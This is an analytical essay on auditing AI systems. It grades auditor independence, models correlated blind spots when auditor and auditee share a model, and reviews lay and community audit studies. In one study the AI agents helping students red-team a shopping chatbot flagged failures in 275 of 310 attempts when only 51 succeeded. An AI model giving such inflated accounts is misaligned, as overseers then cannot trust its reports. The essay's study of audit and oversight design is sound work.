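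| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do auditor and auditee share? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model and tools | The system itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools or safeguards, but a different model version | The company or provider that holds the logs |
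| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody, undetected, once an outside witness has recorded it, though the provider could have made it up beforehand |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI model, and fixed-rule checks can run without the auditee's help | Only someone who broke the protected hardware that produced it |

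The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's auditor who used the auditee's own model to read self-reported logs would get 0. So would Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, published in Anthropic's August report, however perceptive it is. Most audit laws deal only with who controls the auditor, and a law like New York City's doesn't cover whether the auditor's software runs on the same model as the hiring tool.

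#### How much a shared model costs

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same faults. Then:

probability that both miss the fault = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If a company's own check and an outside audit each miss 20% of faults, the company will miss 20 faults out of 100 on average. An auditor with unrelated blind spots will catch 16 of those 20, leaving 4 that both miss. If the auditor's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the company's, the auditor will catch only 8, leaving 12. An auditor with identical blind spots will catch none.

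Hiring more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much. If *n* reviewers have a correlation of *r* with each other, they are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are worth 1.8, and adding more never brings the total above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent ones. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing, but the result suggests that using models from different companies only partly solves the problem.

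Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their scheme to an imagined AI agent that checks purchases and invoices. They calculate how many faults an audit would find and report after the agent missed them, for whichever of four types of fault the audit handles worst.

| Audit | Grades for control, technology and evidence | Faults found and reported, worst type |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
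| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |

On these figures, an internal team with different technology does far better than an outside firm that uses the auditee's model. But these results come from a mathematical model, not from field data. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the main inputs themselves, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault once it is found. They also left out any testing that human auditors do on their own, so the figures are a poor guide to a firm whose staff repeat the important checks by hand. The ranking is plausible, but 8.9% can't be taken as the success rate of real audits.

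Taking the lowest grade can also mislead. The internal team in the third row gets an overall grade of 1, yet it outperforms an audit that is graded 2 on every question and finds 45.8%. A buyer should therefore look at all three grades.

None of the grades measures whether the evidence is complete. A log can be genuine, signed and impossible to alter, and still cover only half the transcripts. Anthropic's first search failed in this way, because records were missing rather than false. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

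### How long a finding lasts

New York City and Illinois both use yearly audits, but a company can update its system every week. It may retrain a hiring tool, change the cutoff score, add a video interview or loosen a chatbot's filter.

Suppose each weekly update has a 2% chance of changing something that would alter the auditor's conclusion. The chance that the conclusion still holds is 0.98²⁶, or about 59%, after 26 updates and about 35% after a year. The real risk per update is unknown and surely varies, but even a small risk adds up quickly. The hiring tool's impact ratio can also change even if the software stays the same, for example because the supermarket opens a branch in a different neighbourhood and attracts other applicants.

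Audits of frontier AI can be out of date by the day they are published. METR's October review covered the models Anthropic had 97 days earlier, and the company had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. The review was still useful because weaknesses in a company's methods tend to persist from one model to the next, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for an assessment of the newest model.

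*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts change. For that to work, the report should name the exact version audited and list the changes that would void its conclusion. For the hiring tool, the auditor could automatically recalculate the impact ratio after every update and investigate further if it moved by more than, say, 0.03. The auditor should see the complete list of updates, because a company that decides for itself which changes are "material" will tend to classify few of them that way. The auditor should also keep some test cases secret.

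Frontier models need more than automatic tests, since much of the risk depends on how staff use the models and whether anyone responds to alarms. Evaluators who work inside the company, as METR's now do at Anthropic, can notice sooner when these practices change. They may also come to like the staff and share their assumptions, which is another reason to rotate evaluators.

### Measuring what access adds

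Researchers could test how much each kind of access helps auditors by planting faults in copies of a hiring tool. They would randomly assign some audit teams to see only the tool's outputs, others to see its internals too, and others to also read documents and interview staff. Some copies should have no planted faults, so that a team can't do well by flagging everything. If teams found most of the faults through documents and interviews, lawmakers could require vendors to provide those first, sparing them some of the cost and risk of opening up their software.

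The same experiment could vary which AI models the teams use. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that results from pairs of reviewers can't show whether some faults escape all reviewers that use the same model, so at least three reviewers would have to check each copy. Repeating the audits after one, three and six months of ordinary updates would show how quickly their conclusions go out of date.

There are too few frontier developers for a large trial, but evaluators could gather data during their normal work. Before opening a company's internal report, METR could read the public version and record its conclusions. After a dozen reviews at several companies, it would know how often the withheld evidence changed those conclusions, and in which direction.

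## What do affected communities find that experts miss?

Internal documents and staff interviews help an auditor find a problem only if somebody at the company has noticed it. The people affected by the system may have noticed other problems. Since 2021, researchers have described many cases of ordinary users and affected people finding faults that earlier tests had missed. It is much less clear that a second team of experts would have missed them too, because researchers have hardly ever hired one to compare.

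### Faults that got past the company

In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague to show that Zoom had failed to recognise his colleague's face. Twitter's software then cropped the picture so that only Madland was visible. Other users started testing the software. Some uploaded tall images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, then swapped them. The software seemed to keep McConnell in the crop either way.

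Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) say those tests failed because users did things Twitter's staff had not anticipated. They also describe a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

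The pattern is convincing, but it comes from cases in which users had already found something. Researchers rarely write case studies about faults that users overlooked. A popular product also has far more users than testers, so users would find more faults even if each of them was worse at finding them.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets about four such episodes, including the cropping software and the Apple Card complaints. At least three of the four led to some kind of change. Twitter apologised, and in May 2021 it removed the cropping algorithm. Researchers had meanwhile tested the users' suspicions by measuring statistically how differently the software treated racial and gender groups.

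Some of the tweets proposed explanations or gathered evidence, while others just spread the news or expressed anger. Li and colleagues conclude that the tweets spreading news or expressing anger seemed especially important for getting a response. The supermarket's applicants would struggle to produce either kind, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection.

### Harms that earlier audits had not reported

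A more systematic approach is to give ordinary people a tool for auditing. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool for examining software that rates how toxic online comments are. Because rating thousands of comments by hand would take one person far too long, the user rates a small number, and IndieLabel predicts her ratings of the rest by comparing her answers with those of other people in the software's training data. It then shows her the topics on which her ratings and the software's differ most.

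Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit Perspective API, a moderation algorithm that Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes as widely used. They found problems that formal audits had already reported and others that those audits had largely neglected. For example, Perspective API missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed.

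This is one of the better studies because its results can be compared with earlier audits. The participants also found the known problems, so their new complaints deserve to be taken seriously. But an expert using the same tool, IndieLabel, might have found the new problems too, in which case the findings would be due to the tool rather than to who used it.

WeAudit, a later platform, lets users test AI image generators, discuss the results and send reports to the people who build them. Its developers tried it for several weeks with 45 users and 10 industry practitioners, and published the results in January 2025. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that the users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and that practitioners thought they could act on the reports. Several of Park's co-authors also built WeAudit, so this assessment is not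 independent.

The queer workshop that Pranav, Valentine and colleagues organised considered a wider range of harms. Each group of four had 30 minutes to examine one system. The group assigned a mental health chatbot for queer young people worried that its training transcripts would contain old ideas about queerness as an illness, but recognised that a chatbot might be the safest source of help for someone with a hostile family. Another group considered the workers who label hateful posts to train moderation software. Queer workers in that job read abuse of people like themselves all day, a harm that an audit of the software's error rates would not capture.

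However, the groups worked from descriptions of imaginary systems, so they produced ideas for tests and did not establish that any product had these faults. Their worksheets may also have steered them towards similar answers. Pranav and colleagues had no expert audit of the same systems for comparison.

### When an accurate answer is still a bad one

Affected communities sometimes disagree with experts about what counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues give the example of asking ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawai'i. It answered that Hawaiians at first welcomed Cook, that tensions grew, and that he died there in 1779. Every statement might pass a fact-check, but the answer left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian culture,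 so for a teacher there the omission is a serious mistake.

Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu, who sketched the auditing tools they wanted. One would show whether an answer reflected Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience. The researchers did not compare the educators with professional auditors. A historian of Hawai'i would surely have caught the omission about Cook, so the example may show only that auditors should hire historians. It is harder to hire someone who knows how a particular class of twelve-year-olds responds to the answer.

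In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, 21 people in Glasgow searched a copy of Wikipedia for "famous doctor" using two programs. On a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, an old-fashioned keyword program scored 0.09 and an AI program scored a perfect 1. The participants agreed that the AI program understood the question better, but they also noticed that the doctors it returned were mostly men and mostly European. They worried about the cumulative effect of seeing Western sources in search after search, which a score for one search can't measure.

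The perfect score did not reflect the skew because it measured only relevance. An expert who had thought to count the women would have found the skew immediately, and researchers in this field already have measures of how fairly a ranking treats different groups. Before the main tasks, the organisers had also tried to get participants thinking about bias by showing them a search for "chemist" that returned few women or people from ethnic minorities.

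### Judging how serious a harm is

The best evidence suggests that lay people and experts agree more than one might expect about how severe harms are. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people to evaluate 13 descriptions of systems that help governments make decisions. The participants' risk ratings broadly matched the severity experts had assigned to the same systems. Participants also applied fairly consistent values while adjusting to each case, which is evidence against the fear that lay judgements are arbitrary.

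The participants were less consistent about what to do next. People who recognised that a system could be biased did not necessarily treat bias as a design priority. An auditor who asks applicants only what is wrong with a hiring tool may therefore misjudge what they want the vendor to fix first.

These 110 people were members of the public, and many may never have dealt with such a system. People who have seem to view these systems differently. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when they were rewarded for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal made recipients only slightly more trusting.

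The study shows that outsiders who try hard to imagine the views of affected people can still get them wrong. For example, an auditor might assume that an appeal button would satisfy most rejected applicants, when it would be easy to ask them. The study measured attitudes, so it can't show who is better at finding faults.

### Lay auditors have blind spots too

The organisers of the search workshops also planted a bad result. In a search for the painkiller Tylenol, one person's biography normally came 17th. The organisers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary, which moved it into the AI program's top five. The participants knew they were there to audit the program, but they had seen it do well on earlier searches and had come to trust it. They accepted the list until the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely.

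Nobody tested experts, who might have been fooled too. Still, this is a reason for caution when asking people to audit a product they like, since they may check it less carefully the better it usually works.

Park and colleagues tested whether AI agents could make lay auditors more effective. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing, to make a shopping chatbot misbehave. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with agents that suggested questions, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half worked alone first.

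| | Without AI agents | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a student's attempts that succeeded | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attempts that students rated as high or critical severity | 14% | 43% |
| Typical length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The agents more than tripled the success rate, though 35 of the 71 students had no success with or without them. Some students said the suggestions gave them ideas they would never have had. Others noticed they were copying the agents' style, which could reduce the variety that makes ordinary users worth asking.

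The students also mostly relied on the agents' judgments instead of their own. An agent reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and in 96% of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Yet by the researchers' count, only 51 of the 310 attempts had succeeded. Some of the other reports may have concerned real faults that the student wasn't looking for, but many were probably false alarms. Where an agent had drafted the report, students submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. A company that received those reports would mostly be reading an AI model's output rather than the students' own assessments.

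People who correctly spot a problem may still misunderstand its cause. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites research showing that lay participants can rely on folk theories of how a system works and often disagree. An applicant might blame her accent when the software was reacting to her pauses. Her complaint would still be useful if somebody tested it properly. Vecchione and colleagues compare community audits with citizen science projects such as volunteer wildlife counts, whose organisers have had years to work out how to correct for uneven sampling and untrained observers.

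### When affected people had leverage

Drivers have contributed their own pay records, which experts could not easily get elsewhere. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, 258 British Uber drivers pooled data on about 1.5 million trips. A single driver can't tell whether a bad month reflects a change in the algorithm or bad luck. The pooled records showed that after Uber introduced a new variable pricing system in 2023, drivers earned less per hour and Uber kept a larger share of fares.

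The academics could obtain the data only through the drivers, who needed their help to analyse that much of it. The audit gave drivers evidence to use in negotiations, in the press or in court, but no power over the pricing system, so a change in their pay would still depend on Uber, a regulator or a judge.

In Amsterdam, affected people were dealing with an elected city government, which developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 pieces of data to label each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked it. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, hoped the model would remove bias from the benefits system, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism.

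The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, and the council objected. *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the council's contribution more positively, as valuable input on the algorithm's design and use. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was also appalled by the plan. The city went ahead with a pilot from April to July 2023.

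Amsterdam never adopted the model. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, treat the project as a lesson in how hard it is to build a fair algorithm. The developers had corrected one bias in early tests, but another appeared in the pilot. The responsible alderman decided to stop the project. Two parties on the city council asked for a technical session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, councillors agreed on 17 April 2024 to end the pilot and all further development.

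So the welfare recipients got the outcome they wanted, but probably not because they had objected. They objected before the pilot, and it went ahead anyway. The politicians stopped the project after seeing how the model performed, and they might have kept it if it had performed well. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, this was consultation. The recipients may still have helped by making the model politically risky. According to the city's account, having to explain the project to them clearly was also an important challenge for the developers.

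### Who does the work, and who keeps the reports

User audits can become a cheap way for companies to get their testing done. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish algorithmic auditing non-profit, shares the AI Now Institute's worry about shifting the burden to individual users, because they may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. Vulnerable communities may find it hardest to take part.

The Glasgow participants received £40 for two and a half hours of looking at search results. Payment helps, but some of the work is also unpleasant. Someone who tests a chatbot for homophobia has to read homophobic answers, and may have to invent cruel questions to provoke them. The people best able to recognise this material are often those it hurts most. Organisers could have an AI agent write the questions and show people only the answers that need human judgement, though the student experiment suggests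 that people may then stop judging for themselves.

The samples also tend to leave out people with little time. Park's auditors were students on one university course, the Glasgow workshops recruited on a campus, and everyone at the queer workshop was attending an AI conference. A warehouse worker with two jobs and an old phone might be too tired to find any faults, but might also find quite different ones.

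Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies that had tried involving users in auditing. Some wanted users' reports partly as evidence to persuade colleagues that fairness work was worth doing. Interviewees also had trouble recruiting people with the relevant experience, and they described public relations risks, legal concerns and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups.

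A vendor can unintentionally discard an important finding if it acts only on problems that a majority of testers report. Suppose 100 people test the video interview, and the three who stammer all report that it misreads their pauses, while the other 97 see nothing wrong. The vendor would discard the three reports. Deng and colleagues' interviewees recognised this danger.

A company can also deliberately fix only the faults that are cheap to fix and ignore the other reports. The four industry practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how much of the system the auditors had covered and whether they could reproduce a failure after a fix. These are reasonable requests, but a company could also use them as a respectable excuse to ignore an applicant who had one bad interview and can't repeat it. An outside body that received its own copy of every report could at least ask what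 happened to the ones the company never mentioned.

### A fair comparison with experts

Studies have measured lay auditors and auditors from affected communities against several baselines, but none had a team of experts audit the same system under the same conditions.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers could compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Users of products already on sale | The companies' own earlier tests |
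| Lam, Gordon and colleagues | 17 people without technical training | Findings from earlier formal audits |
| *All Eyes on the Ranker* | 21 people, many of them students | Standard relevance scores |
| Zhao and colleagues | 22 educators | No other auditors |
| Jackson and colleagues | 110 members of the public | Experts' ratings of severity |
| Pranav and colleagues | 16 queer people with technical backgrounds | No other auditors |
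| Park and colleagues | 71 students | The same students without AI agents |

A better experiment would take several hiring tools, plant some faults in each and leave the tools' own faults in place. Four kinds of team would audit every tool separately, with equal access, time and pay:

- a team of experts
- a second team of experts
- lay people whom the tool is unlikely to disadvantage
- applicants whom it might disadvantage, such as older people and people with disabilities

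The second expert team is essential because any additional reviewers will find something new. Suppose the first team finds 30 real faults, and the affected applicants find 12 that it missed. If the second expert team also finds 12 new faults, the vendor may just need more auditors. If the second expert team finds only four and the unaffected lay people find five, the applicants' experience probably explains the difference. Researchers would need several teams of each kind, since a single team might be unusually good.

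Who decides which faults are real would matter a great deal. A laboratory could repeat the tests to confirm that the software misreads stammers, but it couldn't determine whether that is a harm or an acceptable limitation. If only experts decided, they might reject exactly the findings the experiment is about. A panel of experts and a panel of applicants should therefore each judge every report without knowing who wrote it, and the researchers should publish both sets of judgements. They should also count false alarms, so that a team can't win simply by reporting more faults.

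The same experiment could test the other two claims. Every team would rate the severity of all confirmed faults, including those it had missed, to show whether affected people rank harms differently from experts. Some teams would also go through the hiring process themselves, including the video interview, while others would see only scores and records. If experts who had done the interview found most of what the applicants found, auditors could learn a lot just by using the product.

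One team should consist only of AI agents, because they may already find some of these faults more cheaply than people can. The human teams should either all have the same agents or all work without them. Six months later, the researchers could check which faults the vendors had fixed, and whether those reported by experts were more likely to be fixed.
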